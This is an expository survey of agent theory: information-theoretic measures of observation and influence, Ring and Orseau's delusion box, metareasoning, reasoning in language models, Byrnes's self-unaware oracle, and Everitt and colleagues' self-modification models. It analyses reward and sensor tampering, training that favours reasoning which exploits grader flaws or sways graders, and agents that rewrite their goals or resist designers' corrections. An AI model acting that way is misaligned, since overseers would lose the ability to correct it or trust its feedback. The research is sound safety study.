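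Results from 2026 extend this reasoning from entropy to goals, which requires a measure of failure in bits. An agent's shortfall is minus the base-2 logarithm of its chance of success in each situation, averaged over the situations. An agent that always succeeds has a shortfall of zero, and one that succeeds half the time in every situation has a shortfall of one bit. If a sighted policy always succeeds, the mutual information between its actions and the situation must be at least the shortfall of the best blind policy.

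The proof is short when the sighted policy is deterministic. A blind agent can pick actions at random, each as often as the sighted agent uses it overall. In any situation, its chance of picking the sighted agent's action is at least that action's overall frequency. Its shortfall is therefore at most the entropy of the sighted agent's actions, which for a deterministic policy equals the mutual information between actions and situations. The best blind policy's shortfall is no larger.

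For the valve agent, success might mean opening the valve in hot weather and closing it in cold, with hot and cold weather equally likely. The best blind policy opens it at random half the time and has a shortfall of one bit, so an agent that always gets it right must have at least one bit of information about the weather. If the agent could also jam the valve in the wrong position every time, the entropy theorem would no longer show that a successful agent had observed anything, because a blind agent could make failure certain, and a certain result has no entropy. The goal version needs a correction term for agents that usually but not always succeed.

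Under the goal version, an agent that always delivers one particular message in the password example needs 50 bits of information, because its best strategy without observations is a random guess, which succeeds with probability 2⁻⁵⁰. Knowing the password therefore removes no entropy, makes up a shortfall of 50 bits, and lets the agent choose among about a million bits' worth of outcomes. Because these measures differ so much, a claim about how many bits observations are worth means little unless it states which measure it uses.

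A policy can also contain information about the environment before the agent observes anything. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates how much someone could learn about an environment from its optimal policy if they started with no knowledge of how likely each action is to lead to each state. Any given policy is optimal in only some of the possible environments, so learning which policy is optimal narrows them down. The result doesn't specify how the agent stores this information. For example, if a valve is equally likely to have normal or reversed wiring, the right policy reveals which wiring it has, even if the agent can't sense the wiring and got its policy from training or a programmer.

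### Empowerment and plasticity

Empowerment generalises the measure of power used in the password example, which was how much information an agent's actions carry into the result. Klyubin and colleagues originally defined it in 2005 as the maximum of I(*A*₁…*A*ₙ; *O*ₙ), the mutual information between a sequence of *n* actions and the observation that follows it. Because the maximum is taken over all probability distributions for the sequence, *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of the interface between agent and environment, though a particular controller may use much less of it.

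Unlike Garrabrant's strict definition of control, empowerment measures partial influence. If an agent chooses between two visible outcomes, and a meteor has a 1% chance of making the choice irrelevant, the agent's empowerment falls only from 1 bit to 0.99 bits.

*Prediction and Empowerment*, a working draft (Csaky, 2026), shows that when actions fully determine the outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach. For the tank in the previous section, the billion or so thirty-minute sequences lead to only 31 outcomes: a water level from 0 to 29 centimetres, or an overflow. The agent's empowerment is therefore about 5 bits. If it can observe only whether the tank has overflowed, its empowerment falls to 1 bit.

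This example shows a problem with using empowerment to measure safety. The agent can flood the building in both cases, and its empowerment fell from 5 bits to 1 only because it sees less. Empowerment as originally defined covers only effects that the agent then observes, so withholding observations lowers it even though the agent can still cause the same flood. The definition in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* also allows the state of the environment to be used in place of the observation, and a designer would need that version. Even that version counts outcomes without considering how bad they are.

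*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* defines plasticity, the reverse of empowerment, as how much an agent's observations influence its later actions. It adds up, over all steps, the information that past observations give about the next action beyond what earlier actions give. A heater that switches on every other step regardless of the temperature has zero plasticity. For a set of possible environments, the definition uses the one where the influence is largest.

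Because agent and environment are formally interchangeable, an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. When Alice and Bob play poker, each player's actions are the other's observations, so Alice's influence on Bob is the same quantity as Bob's responsiveness to Alice. Any agent therefore has zero empowerment in an environment that does not respond to its actions.

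*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* also proves a limit on the two quantities together. For a given agent and environment over the same *n* steps,

empowerment + plasticity ≤ *n* × min(log₂ |*O*|, log₂ |*A*|).

The total mutual information between the actions and the observations splits exactly into an outward part, from actions to observations, and an inward part, from observations to actions. This total cannot exceed what either sequence can carry. The room heater's eleven possible readings could carry almost 3.5 bits per step, but its two actions can carry only one, so the total is at most one bit per step, or six bits an hour.

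The paper illustrates the trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the light changes at random and the lever does nothing, so the mouse keeps receiving new information but has no influence. In the rightmost room, the lever fully determines the light, so the mouse has complete influence but learns nothing new by looking. In the rooms between, the mouse has some influence and receives some new information.

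An agent does not have to give up influence in order to learn, because the limit applies to one stretch of time and the agent can learn first and act later. The mouse can walk from one end of the row to the other, and an agent can read a password now and use it tomorrow.

Csaky gives a related limit that a designer could set directly. If an agent and its environment interact only through an interface that carries at most *b* bits in total, the agent's influence on the environment and the information it receives add up to at most *b* bits. A budget of 1,000 bits would rule out the million-bit message but still allow a 50-bit password and a short, harmful command. The limit also fails if the agent and its environment have another connection that the designer has overlooked.

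Low plasticity doesn't prove that an agent ignores its observations either. In a deterministic environment, every agent has zero plasticity because its actions determine its observations. The paper suggests variants that measure how observations influence an agent's internal state or choice of policy. These may avoid the problem for agents with limited memory, but the paper leaves them to future work.

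### When the actions reach the sensor

So far, observations have been information the agent uses to pursue a goal. If the goal itself is defined in terms of observations, the agent may do best by controlling what it observes. Ring and Orseau study this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) with an imaginary device they call a delusion box.

The box sits between the environment and the agent. Each of the agent's actions combines an ordinary action, which goes to the environment, with a small program, which goes to the box. The environment produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At first the program leaves observations unchanged. Ring and Orseau consider four agents that maximise different things. All four are modelled on AIXI, the idealised planner from the first section.

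| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward that arrives with each observation | Sets the reward to its maximum of 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined on observations, the sooner the better | Produces the shortest series of observations that meets the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of the next observation | Produces a predictable series |
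| Knowledge-seeking | Information about the environment | Does not use it consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent may use the box even if it is not certain that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability it assigns to the box existing and *r* the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box yields an expected reward of at least *P*. Not using it yields at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), assuming the agent would get the maximum reward if there were no box. The agent therefore uses the box once *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). If *r* is 0.5, that threshold is two thirds.

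The reinforcement-learning agent replaces only its reward and can still see the world accurately. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations and so blind themselves. The knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to do this, because it would learn nothing new about the environment from observations its own program produced. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already knows the true environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. They call their results statements and arguments, not theorems and proofs, and the agents are ideal planners that no one could build. A trained program that had never come across the sensor's controls might not use them.

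The heating controller could face the same situation. Its reward depends on the thermometer reading, not on the room's actual temperature. If one of its actions could change the thermometer's calibration, the best policy would be to fix the reading at 20 and leave the room cold. Removing that action would help only if no other action has a similar effect. For example, a controller that could move a small heater around the room might put it next to the thermometer.

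Another remedy is to change the agent's goal and leave its actions alone. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes defining the goal on the agent's model of the environment instead of on its observations. A heating controller built this way would estimate the room's temperature from everything it had done and seen. Tampering with the thermometer would not raise its score, because its model would include the tampering. This requires an accurate model, but the paper argues that an agent with a bad model will have simpler and more serious problems anyway, such as possibly mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. The designer would still have to identify which part of a learned model represents the room's temperature, and a formal list of actions and observations does not include that information.

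### What an agent can do without looking

Withholding an observation deprives an agent of feedback, but the agent still has what it already knows and what it can work out from its other observations.

Suppose a designer removes the temperature from the sensor's packet but leaves the time. The room is too cold half the time, and the agent can guess from the time of day whether it is too cold now, with 90% accuracy. By the same calculation as for the unreliable sensor, the agent still has 0.53 of the original bit. To remove the rest, the designer would have to find and remove everything else correlated with the temperature. Agents with broad knowledge can make much longer chains of inference, including about a world they have never observed, which matters for the confined systems in a later section.

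An agent can also predict the results of its actions. If it knows that the tank starts empty and how fast it fills, it can cause an overflow in exactly thirty minutes without seeing the water. Observations add nothing in a deterministic environment whose rules and starting state the agent knows, because it can calculate in advance everything it would see.

Feedback helps an agent when something unpredictable happens. Suppose a blind agent plans to fill a tank by opening a valve for thirty minutes. If a passer-by opens a drain after ten minutes, the plan will fail, while an agent that sees the water level can keep the valve open for longer. Withholding observations is therefore most effective against plans that need repeated correction. It does little to prevent harm that takes one action or a short sequence with predictable results.

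Limiting what an agent observes can also cause accidents. An agent that is supposed to fill a tank to 20 centimetres but can't observe the water level will make the tank overflow if someone has already half filled it.

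## When does an agent's own thinking count as an action?

An agent computes between an observation and its next action, which takes time and electricity. An agent with limited computing power has to work on some questions and neglect others. In some designs, a fixed program decides which questions to work on. In others, the agent chooses what to work out next just as it chooses its outward actions, so its computation includes computational actions.

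### What a computation is worth

The theory of rational metareasoning, classically stated in Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), treats the choice of what to compute and when to stop as a decision problem. In this theory, a computation is worth doing if the expected improvement in the agent's decision outweighs the time and resources it uses. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes the result as a second decision process on top of the ordinary one. Its states are the agent's beliefs, and its actions are the available computations, plus one that ends deliberation and makes the agent act on its current beliefs.

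If the agent can do only one more computation *c* before it acts, the value of that computation is

VOC(*c*) = E[max *m*′(*a*)] − max *m*(*a*) − cost(*c*),

where *m*(*a*) is the agent's current estimate of what outward action *a* will pay and *m*′(*a*) is its estimate after seeing the result of *c*. Each maximum runs over the outward actions, and the expectation runs over the possible results.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) describes an agent with three outward actions. A risky action yields −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, a steady action yields 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, and a fixed action yields a known amount, say 0. The agent can calculate exactly what the risky or the steady action will yield, but each calculation lowers its total payoff by 0.2. If it calculates nothing, it takes the steady action, for an expected payoff of 1.

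Calculating the risky payoff is worthwhile. Half the time the answer is 1.5 and the agent switches to the risky action. Otherwise it stays with the steady action and expects 1. The average is 1.25, so the calculation is worth 1.25 − 1 − 0.2 = 0.05. Calculating the steady payoff and then acting is a waste, with a value of −0.2, because the agent would take the steady action whatever it found. Even the worse result, 0.25, beats the expected payoff of the other two actions. But if the fixed action pays 1 instead of 0, the agent switches to it when the steady payoff turns out to be 0.25. Calculating the steady payoff is then worth 0.175, while calculating the risky payoff is still worth 0.05.

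Both calculations resolve exactly one bit of uncertainty, so counting bits would not distinguish them. In *Search as Computation Allocation*, Tuisov (2026) constructs problems in which the most informative computation yields an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value.

The one-step formula can also undervalue a computation that makes another one useful. Suppose the fixed action is again worth 0, and the agent calculates the steady payoff and gets 0.25. Calculating the risky payoff is now attractive, because a result of 1.5 would be a large improvement. A plan that includes this follow-up is worth 0.0125 more than acting at once, even though the formula values its first step at −0.2. Hay and colleagues prove that the optimal policy keeps computing whenever the one-step rule does, but the one-step rule often stops too early.

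They also show that a penalty for each computation limits the average number of computations but not the maximum. The expected number can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the penalty. But in some problems the results can keep cancelling each other out, and the best policy continues computing for as long as they do. A designer who wants a firm limit on thinking has to impose it directly.

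Choosing what to compute also takes computation, and Tuisov notes that solving this decision problem exactly is generally as hard as solving the original one. Practical systems therefore choose with a rule that needs little computation. The agent does not choose the steps of this rule, so even an agent that selects its own computations performs some that it did not select.

Tuisov's model covers computations that matter only through the final decision and the resources they use. It excludes computations that change the outside world directly, such as a long calculation that warms the room heater's thermometer.

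### Why AIXI never has to choose

Free computation, like an extra observation, cannot lower the best achievable score. AIXI has unlimited computation, so it does not need to ration it. Wyeth (2025) concludes in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that the theory of AIXI cannot directly address limited reasoning, since AIXI would have no use for a calculator or scratchpad. He tried to devise a version of AIXI that sends a few bits of advice to a weaker reasoner, but found little of interest to say about it because AIXI is too powerful.

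Wyeth also discusses a thought experiment by Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An agent can take one prize from a box, or crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking it requires a very long calculation, and the box destroys its contents if its thermometer detects too much heat from the agent. Soares argued that AIXI could not account for this danger because it does not model itself as hardware. Wyeth replies that if a practical approximation of AIXI controls what its hardware computes, it would learn which computations are associated with heat. Without that control, it can still learn to predict that it will heat up in such situations, though Wyeth considers the game somewhat unfair to it.

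Making computation an action therefore lets an agent learn the physical side effects of its own thinking. Once it has, it can avoid those effects, as in the box game, or use them. For example, a heating controller could learn to warm its own thermometer by running computations.

### Thoughts in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can use the text it writes while working on a problem as a scratchpad. In 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between commands to outside software and written "thoughts". ReAct includes these thoughts in the action space, although they do not change the outside environment and return no observation. CoALA, a framework that Theodore Sumers and colleagues published in 2023, lists three kinds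 of internal action: reasoning, retrieval from long-term memory, and learning, which can include rewriting the agent's weights or code (covered in a later section).

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide an agent's actions by where their information comes from. Internal actions rearrange what the model already has in its weights and its current text, while external actions bring in new information or change the environment. CoALA treats a search of a notes database as internal, but Wang and colleagues' definition seems to make it external, because the database lies outside the model. For safety, who else can write to the database matters more than whether the search is classed as internal or external.

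Neither scheme explains why a system would learn to think, since a thought brings no reward by itself. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) addresses this with a thought Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has environment states, outward actions, rewards, and probabilities for the next state. A thought Markov decision process adds thought states and thought actions. At each step the agent takes either an outward action or a thought action. A thought action changes the thought state but leaves the environment unchanged and brings no reward. The agent's policy depends on both the environment state and the thought state, so a thought can change what the agent does next.

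In this model the best possible policy never thinks, because thoughts delay rewards. With a discount factor γ, a policy that has *k* thoughts before acting gets only γ^*k* times the value of acting the same way immediately. With γ = 0.9, two thoughts reduce the value by 19%. The proof assumes that the policy can store the right action for every situation, which no network of limited size could do in a complex world.

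A policy that is still learning can gain from thinking. Hanna and Corrado analyse policy iteration, a method that repeatedly evaluates the current policy and then switches to whichever action looks best in each state. They prove that it switches to a thought only if the current policy's expected reward is higher after the thought than before it. Suppose the best outward action is worth 0.5 and reward is discounted by 0.9 for each step of delay. A thought that leads to a policy worth 0.6 is the better choice, since 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, but a thought that leads to a policy worth 0.55 is not, since 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495.

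An agent in a row of ten squares illustrates the proof. Its goal is at the right-hand end, and it has two thought states. Its starting policy walks away from the goal in one thought state and towards it in the other. After one round of policy iteration, the agent thinks, which switches it to the better thought state, and then walks to the goal. After four rounds it no longer thinks when it is close to the goal, and after ten it never thinks. Reward alone can thus teach a system to think if the starting policy already contains useful behaviour that a thought can trigger.

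Language models start with a lot of such behaviour. Hanna and Corrado count a token as a thought if it does not affect how a grader evaluates the response. DeepSeek-R1, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, writes its thoughts in a marked block. Its training rewarded well-formed blocks, but the program that checked the answers did not receive their contents.

To test whether thoughts help, Hanna and Corrado asked eleven open models to add sets of five four-digit numbers. No model got more than 7.2% right unaided. When Hanna and Corrado wrote the partial sums into the prompt, leaving each model a single addition to do, accuracy ranged from 28.5% to 96.1%. This shows that models can use such text, but is weaker evidence that they would produce it. Hanna and Corrado did not then train the models with rewards.

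Another of their experiments bears on whether a designer can remove thinking from an action space. They trained a network to imitate an agent in a 5 × 5 grid that output a signal, then walked to the lower right corner if the signal was A or the upper left corner if it was B. The signals had no effect on the grid. They then rewarded the network for visiting the lower right corner and afterwards the upper left. It quickly learned to output A, walk to the lower right, output B and walk to the upper left. Networks without the imitation training never learned the task, whether or not they could output signals.

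When the experimenters blocked the signals, the pretrained network still learned the task, though much more slowly. Ordinary moves took over the signals' role. The network's input included the record of its own moves, so after two or three steps down, for example, it tended to keep heading for the lower right corner. The agent could still steer itself without the actions labelled as thoughts, but less easily.

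### Three ways to leave thinking out

A designer who says that an agent's computation is excluded from its actions might mean any of three things. The computation may be unlisted, meaning the stated action space does not include it. It may be unplanned, meaning no procedure compares it with alternatives and picks it for its expected results. Or it may be unselected, meaning training does not favour it on the basis of its results.

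In the room heater example, training can select a calculation that is neither listed as an action nor planned. Suppose a designer tests two programs on the real device, both of which switch the heater on below 20 degrees. One of them also runs a pointless calculation whenever the reading is low, which warms the thermometer by a degree. When the room is at 18 degrees, this program gets a reading of 19 and a reward of −1, while the other gets a reward of −2. If the designer keeps the program that scores higher on cold days, the pointless calculation is kept with it. In a simulator that ignores heat from the processor, the calculation would not have improved the program's score.

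The table applies the three meanings to a language model. Activations are the numbers a network calculates between its input and its next token.

| Step | Is it in the stated action space? | Does a planner choose it? | Does training select it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations within one pass | No | Usually not | Yes, through the weights |
| Reasoning text | Yes if the list consists of tokens, no if it consists of tool commands | Only if a search compares several drafts | Yes, if rewards depend on what follows it |
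| Tool calls | Yes | Only if a search compares possible calls | Yes, if training includes tools |

The weights and the input determine a network's activations, so normally nothing compares one set of activations with another. A network can still use them to plan. Hanna and Corrado cite work by Bush and colleagues, who examined the inside of a network trained by reward alone and found that it planned outward actions by proposing and evaluating future sequences of them. So a trained system may plan even if its source code contains no planner.

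A tool call can serve the same purpose as a thought. A model can add numbers in its reasoning text or send them to a calculator program, and Wang and colleagues treat these as two ways to resolve the same uncertainty. But the calculator call passes through other software and may have effects there that reasoning text would not.

Rewarding only the final answer does not leave the reasoning unselected. Suppose a model begins a problem with one of two lines of reasoning, each half the time. One leads to a correct answer in 90% of cases and the other in 40%, so the average reward *J* is 0.65. If the model converts a score θ for each line of reasoning *z* into a probability π(*z*) in the usual way, the average reward changes with that score at the rate

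∂*J*/∂θ(*z*) = π(*z*) (*V*(*z*) − *J*),

where *V*(*z*) is the average reward after reasoning *z*. The rate is +0.125 for the better line and −0.125 for the worse one. Training by gradient therefore makes the better line more common, even if no grader ever reads it.

The same formula applies regardless of how the reasoning affects the reward. If the reasoning affects the reward only through the answer, training favours reasoning that produces well-graded answers, including answers that exploit a flaw in the grading. If a person who reads the reasoning can influence the grade, training also favours reasoning that sways that person.

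### Gwern's case for letting systems choose

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that only supply information will lose out to systems that act. One reason is economic, because if human review takes half the time of each trade, even an infinitely fast trading program can only double the overall speed. Gwern's main argument is about intelligence, and holds that the methods that learn which outward actions to take can also learn which parts of an input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to train on, which outside tools to use and how to design the next network. A system that makes these choices well should learn more from the same data and computing power.

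Gwern gives what he calls a trivial proof that an agent able to act can always match a system restricted to answers, and can sometimes beat it, because the agent can also choose not to act. For the same reason, removing actions never improves the best possible policy. The proof does not establish which system will do better after real training. In the experiments described earlier, training found better policies when masks removed useless actions, and Gwern's proof similarly requires that the agent have enough data to learn when to stop acting.

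Wang and colleagues argue that a model which calls a tool for problems it could solve by reasoning gets no practice at solving them itself, so its own ability stops improving. They recommend calling a tool only when the model cannot reliably finish the task without one. This would limit how often the model uses its tools, but the tools would remain in its action space, and the model would have to estimate its own reliability.

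The evidence for Gwern's position is strongest for choices inside the computation. One of his main examples is attention, which lets a network weight some parts of its input more than others and is now standard in language models. Hanna and Corrado's grid experiment and DeepSeek-R1 suggest that learned thinking helps as well. But none of these gains required the system to gather its own data or redesign itself. A designer could accept Gwern's argument about attention and reasoning text and still withhold tools, though the system would then fail at tasks that need fresh information.

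### Byrnes's self-unaware oracle

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a system that would do a lot of computation without choosing any of it for its effects on the world. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* describes an oracle, an AI whose only outputs are answers to questions. It would learn by predicting hidden parts of its data, such as missing words on web pages, and build a model of the world that has no concept of "me". That model might include, from news reports, an AI project running on a supercomputer in Mexico, but the oracle could not infer that it was that project.

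Users looking for a cancer treatment would ask the program for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers one within ten years. The program would calculate an answer, write it to disk and stop. Byrnes argued that such a system would not manipulate people or try to preserve itself, because it would not know that its calculations were physical events.

In the discussion below the post, Byrnes says that a system needs two kinds of knowledge to use its own processing to affect the world. It has to know what it is doing, for example that it has written a zero to a certain register, and what happens outside as a result, for example that programmers see the zero and change their behaviour. His design withholds the first kind. One commenter suggested withholding the second kind instead, but doubted that anyone could do it thoroughly. At a company where he had worked, staff could trace customer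 data that met the European legal standard for anonymity to within three people.

Another commenter accepted that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe but saw no way to build one. A system that affects the world can often predict it better if its model of the world includes its own influence, and training for accurate prediction would favour such a model. Byrnes withdrew two of his examples of self-unaware systems. One was any deterministic program that takes an input and returns an output without further contact with the world. The other was an ideal predictor that searches all computable models, but the model it picks might include a concept of itself.

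Another objection is that evolution has no concept of itself and no plan, yet it has produced organisms that preserve themselves and acquire resources. The comparison is loose, because evolution selects organisms for survival, while Byrnes's training process would select models for accurate prediction. But it shows that self-unawareness rules out only planning, and that selection can produce similar behaviour without it.

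Byrnes replaced the proposal within weeks. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* he calls self-unawareness unnecessary and possibly harmful, since a system that does not know how it came to believe something may be worse at correcting its beliefs. Instead, he proposes that the designers fix the training data and its order in advance and freeze the model after training. The system then answers questions about worlds without advanced AI, and is not allowed to ask for more data or run simulations in other software.

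Byrnes's argument depends mostly on the training data being fixed. When the model predicts a hidden word wrongly, gradient descent adjusts it so that it would have done better on that word. Training doesn't reward a strategy for making future files easier to predict, because the files are already fixed. It still selects among the model's computations, but only for their effect on predictions of those files. Physical side effects could still influence what the model learns. If a computer takes longer to read ones than zeros from memory, and the model has access to the timing, training will favour a model that uses the delay to predict the data. Byrnes considered this harmless and expected ordinary security engineering to fix it.

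The restrictions rule out many of the choices Gwern wants a system to make. Byrnes himself asks what should direct such a model's attention, since an entomologist and a botanist learn different things from the same garden because their goals differ. His argument also assumes that people choose the learning algorithm. In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, written later in August 2019, he says that an automated search over learning algorithms would be worse, because it might find a system that looks like a predictor but has its own goals. Gwern's list includes letting AI systems design AI systems, so the two positions conflict directly on this point, but they conflict much less over reasoning that affects the world only through an answer.

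Byrnes later became less confident that fixed data would prevent manipulation, and added a note to the August post saying he was no longer excited about the direction. According to a comment under his *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), a strict version would require that if the trained model runs a billion processor instructions, each one runs for reasons unrelated to any effect the system anticipates outside its own algorithm. Engineers can check from the code whether the data are fixed and whether the system can call other software, but not why each instruction runs. Two models that give identical answers could differ in this respect.

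## Does leaving self-modification out of the action space prevent it?

A designer can leave actions that rewrite an agent's own program out of its action space. This prevents self-modification if none of the agent's outputs can reach the program. But if an output can reach it and the agent's model of the world omits that fact, the agent has no reason to avoid the output and may change itself by accident. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines ideal planners, making self-modification part of every action to determine which planners would use it.

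### Actions that choose the next policy

In the ordinary model, one policy chooses every action. Everitt and colleagues replace each action with a pair consisting of a world action, such as a chess move, and the name of the policy that will choose the next pair. An agent leaves itself unchanged by always naming its current policy.

The model uses names for policies because no agent could choose among all policies. Each policy's outputs include a choice of policy, so a set of options containing every policy would have to be larger than itself. The names could be computer programs, for example, which would leave some policies without a name.

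In this model, self-modification is easy to leave out of the action space. If the set of names has only one member, every action installs the same policy, so the agent is an ordinary one that cannot change itself.

A second version of the model replaces policy names with utility functions, which score each step from 0 to 1. Each action then consists of a world action and the utility function that the agent will use from the next step on. Changing the utility function also changes the policy, because the agent will choose actions that suit the new function.

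Both versions overstate what a real agent could do, since they allow any modification at any time. They also assume that the environment responds only to world actions, and that no utility function rewards or punishes a modification as such. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification here, because a single policy already covers every history. (The next section deals with changes through memory and training.)

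### Three ways to value a future self

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an intelligent agent that plays chess by typing moves such as "Knight F3" into a text interface. After each move, it receives the state of the game and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether anyone has just won. The designer expects the agent to look for good moves, but a bug in the interface also lets it enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. This command is therefore part of the implemented action space, even though the stated one contains only chess moves.

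Whether a planner would use the command depends on how it values the future. Let *h*′ be the history after an action and the environment's response, *u*ₜ the agent's current goal, and *u*ₜ₊₁ the goal that the action installs. Let π be the policy under evaluation and πₜ₊₁ the policy that the action installs. The three definitions are:

- Hedonistic: *Q* = E[*u*ₜ₊₁(*h*′) + γ *V*^π(*h*′)]
- Ignorant: *Q* = E[*u*ₜ(*h*′) + γ *V*^π(*h*′)]
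- Realistic: *Q* = E[*u*ₜ(*h*′) + γ *V*^πₜ₊₁(*h*′)]

A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the goal it will have at that step, while ignorant and realistic agents score the whole future by the goal they have now. An ignorant agent predicts that its current policy will keep choosing its actions, while a realistic agent predicts that the newly installed policy will choose them.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and honest play earns 0.5 per step. The discount weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so honest play is worth 5. In the model, the agent can change its goal and make a normal move in the same step. Suppose the modified agent then stops trying to win and earns no further reward under the original goal.

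| Agent | Goal that scores the future | Policy expected to act | Value of modifying | Value of not modifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Current | 10 | 5 |
| Ignorant | Current | Current | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Current | Newly installed | 0.5 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent counts a score of 1 at every step after it issues the command. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing honestly whether or not it issues the command. The realistic agent counts 0.5 for the move it makes now and nothing afterwards.

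A general theorem supports each row. Theorem 14 shows that always installing the goal "return 1" is an optimal policy for the hedonistic agent. No step can score more than 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and this one reaches that limit in every environment. It would still do so if the agent correctly predicted how its modified self would behave. Everitt and colleagues worry most about this agent because, in the worst case, it would care only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect score. They add that it might instead not mind being switched off, but they do not work out which conditions lead to which result.

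Theorem 15 compares two policies for the ignorant agent that are identical except that, at one point, they install different successors. The world action is the same, so the agent expects the same responses from the environment. It also expects the same later actions, because its prediction ignores the successor. The two policies therefore have the same value, and an optimal ignorant agent may install any successor, including one that performs as badly as possible.

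Theorem 16 shows that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it installs will act just as well by the original goal, whatever the agent observes. The proof goes step by step. Suppose the agent's current policy is optimal and the agent considers a successor that would act badly after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so this successor has a lower expected value than the original policy, and an agent following an optimal policy would not choose it.

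This result allows harmless modifications, such as a faster program that behaves the same way. It also allows a successor that would act badly in situations that will never arise. Earlier work by Bill Hibbard had proved only that some optimal policy does not modify itself. That is a much weaker assurance because it also holds for ignorant agents, which are indifferent to self-modification and may just happen not to do it.

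Theorem 16 protects the agent's goal but not its evidence, so a realistic chess agent might still tamper with the program that reports the result of the game, as in the delusion box. The theorems may also not apply to trained programs, because their definitions describe planners that calculate the value of possible futures. Everitt and colleagues associate the hedonistic agent with reinforcement learning, but a trained program may not maximise any of the three quantities.

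### When the omission works

The chess agent's designer could leave the command out in two ways. One is to put a filter between the agent and the game that passes on only legal moves. If the command was the only way to reach the utility function, the set of names now really does have only one member. Even the hedonistic agent, which would want a different goal, then has no way to install one.

The other way is to leave the bug in place and give the agent a model of the world in which typing affects only the chessboard. This agent is ignorant in the formal sense. It does not plan to change itself, but the bug still lets it do so, and it evaluates the command like any other string with the same effect on the game.

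Indifference may be less safe in a physical machine than in the model. The model lets the agent combine any world action with any modification, so an agent choosing among millions of equally good strings would seldom pick the wrong one. Physical machines often tie the action and the modification together. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock, and the rover cannot take that path without the damage.

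Suppose that in the chess example, one unusual output earns 0.6 instead of 0.5 on the current step but corrupts the agent's program, so that it earns nothing afterwards. The ignorant agent values this output at 0.6 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.1, which is more than the 5 it expects from honest play, so it chooses the output. The true value is 0.6, so the agent loses most of the reward it could have expected in exchange for an extra 0.1 on one step.

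Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent with any chance of finding a way to modify itself must be able to predict the consequences. This advice suits an agent that judges the future by its current goal, but it would make a hedonistic agent more dangerous. A hedonistic agent will not look for a command it does not know about, but gains 5 from using it once it knows the command exists. Keeping agents ignorant of self-modification therefore reduces the risk from a badly designed agent while putting a well-designed one at risk. That ignorance is also hard to maintain, since Everitt and colleagues expect in the same paper that highly intelligent agents will work out how they could be altered.

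### What a realistic agent resists

A realistic agent tries to keep its current goal, even if that goal contains mistakes. Suppose the chess agent's designers discover an error in its goal and want to install a better one, and that after the change the agent would earn nothing by the old goal. As before, the agent values the future at 0.5 if its goal is replaced and 5 if it is kept, so it has reason to give up anything worth less than 4.5 to stop the designers. The 2016 model does not include people who change the agent from outside, but Everitt and colleagues expect the agent to resist them too.

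Some agents are designed to learn their goal from people over time, so the goal changes as they find out more. A realistic agent of this kind would prefer to install a version of itself that no longer learns, because that version would keep pursuing the agent's current goal. Exploration creates a similar problem. Many learning agents occasionally try an action that looks inferior in case it turns out better. This usually lowers the expected score, so a realistic agent may install a successor that never explores.

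*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to construct goals that an agent will let people update. The agent plans with a modified model of the world in which its goal persists even when people send an update through a designated channel. It has no reason to block the channel, because it predicts that the update will change nothing. Its indifference resembles the ignorant agent's, but the designer limits it to that channel because the agent is also meant to refuse updates from anyone else. To use this method, a designer has to inspect the machine to learn which ways the goal can be changed and which of them people control.

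### Small errors that accumulate

Theorem 16 assumes a perfect planner. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if the planner falls slightly short. They call an agent an ε-optimiser if the expected value of its choices is at most ε below the best possible. In the same model, they proved that by step *t* the agent's expected loss over the rest of its future can be as large as

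min(ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ)),

give or take a factor of γ. The first term grows exponentially, and the second is the most that any agent could lose.

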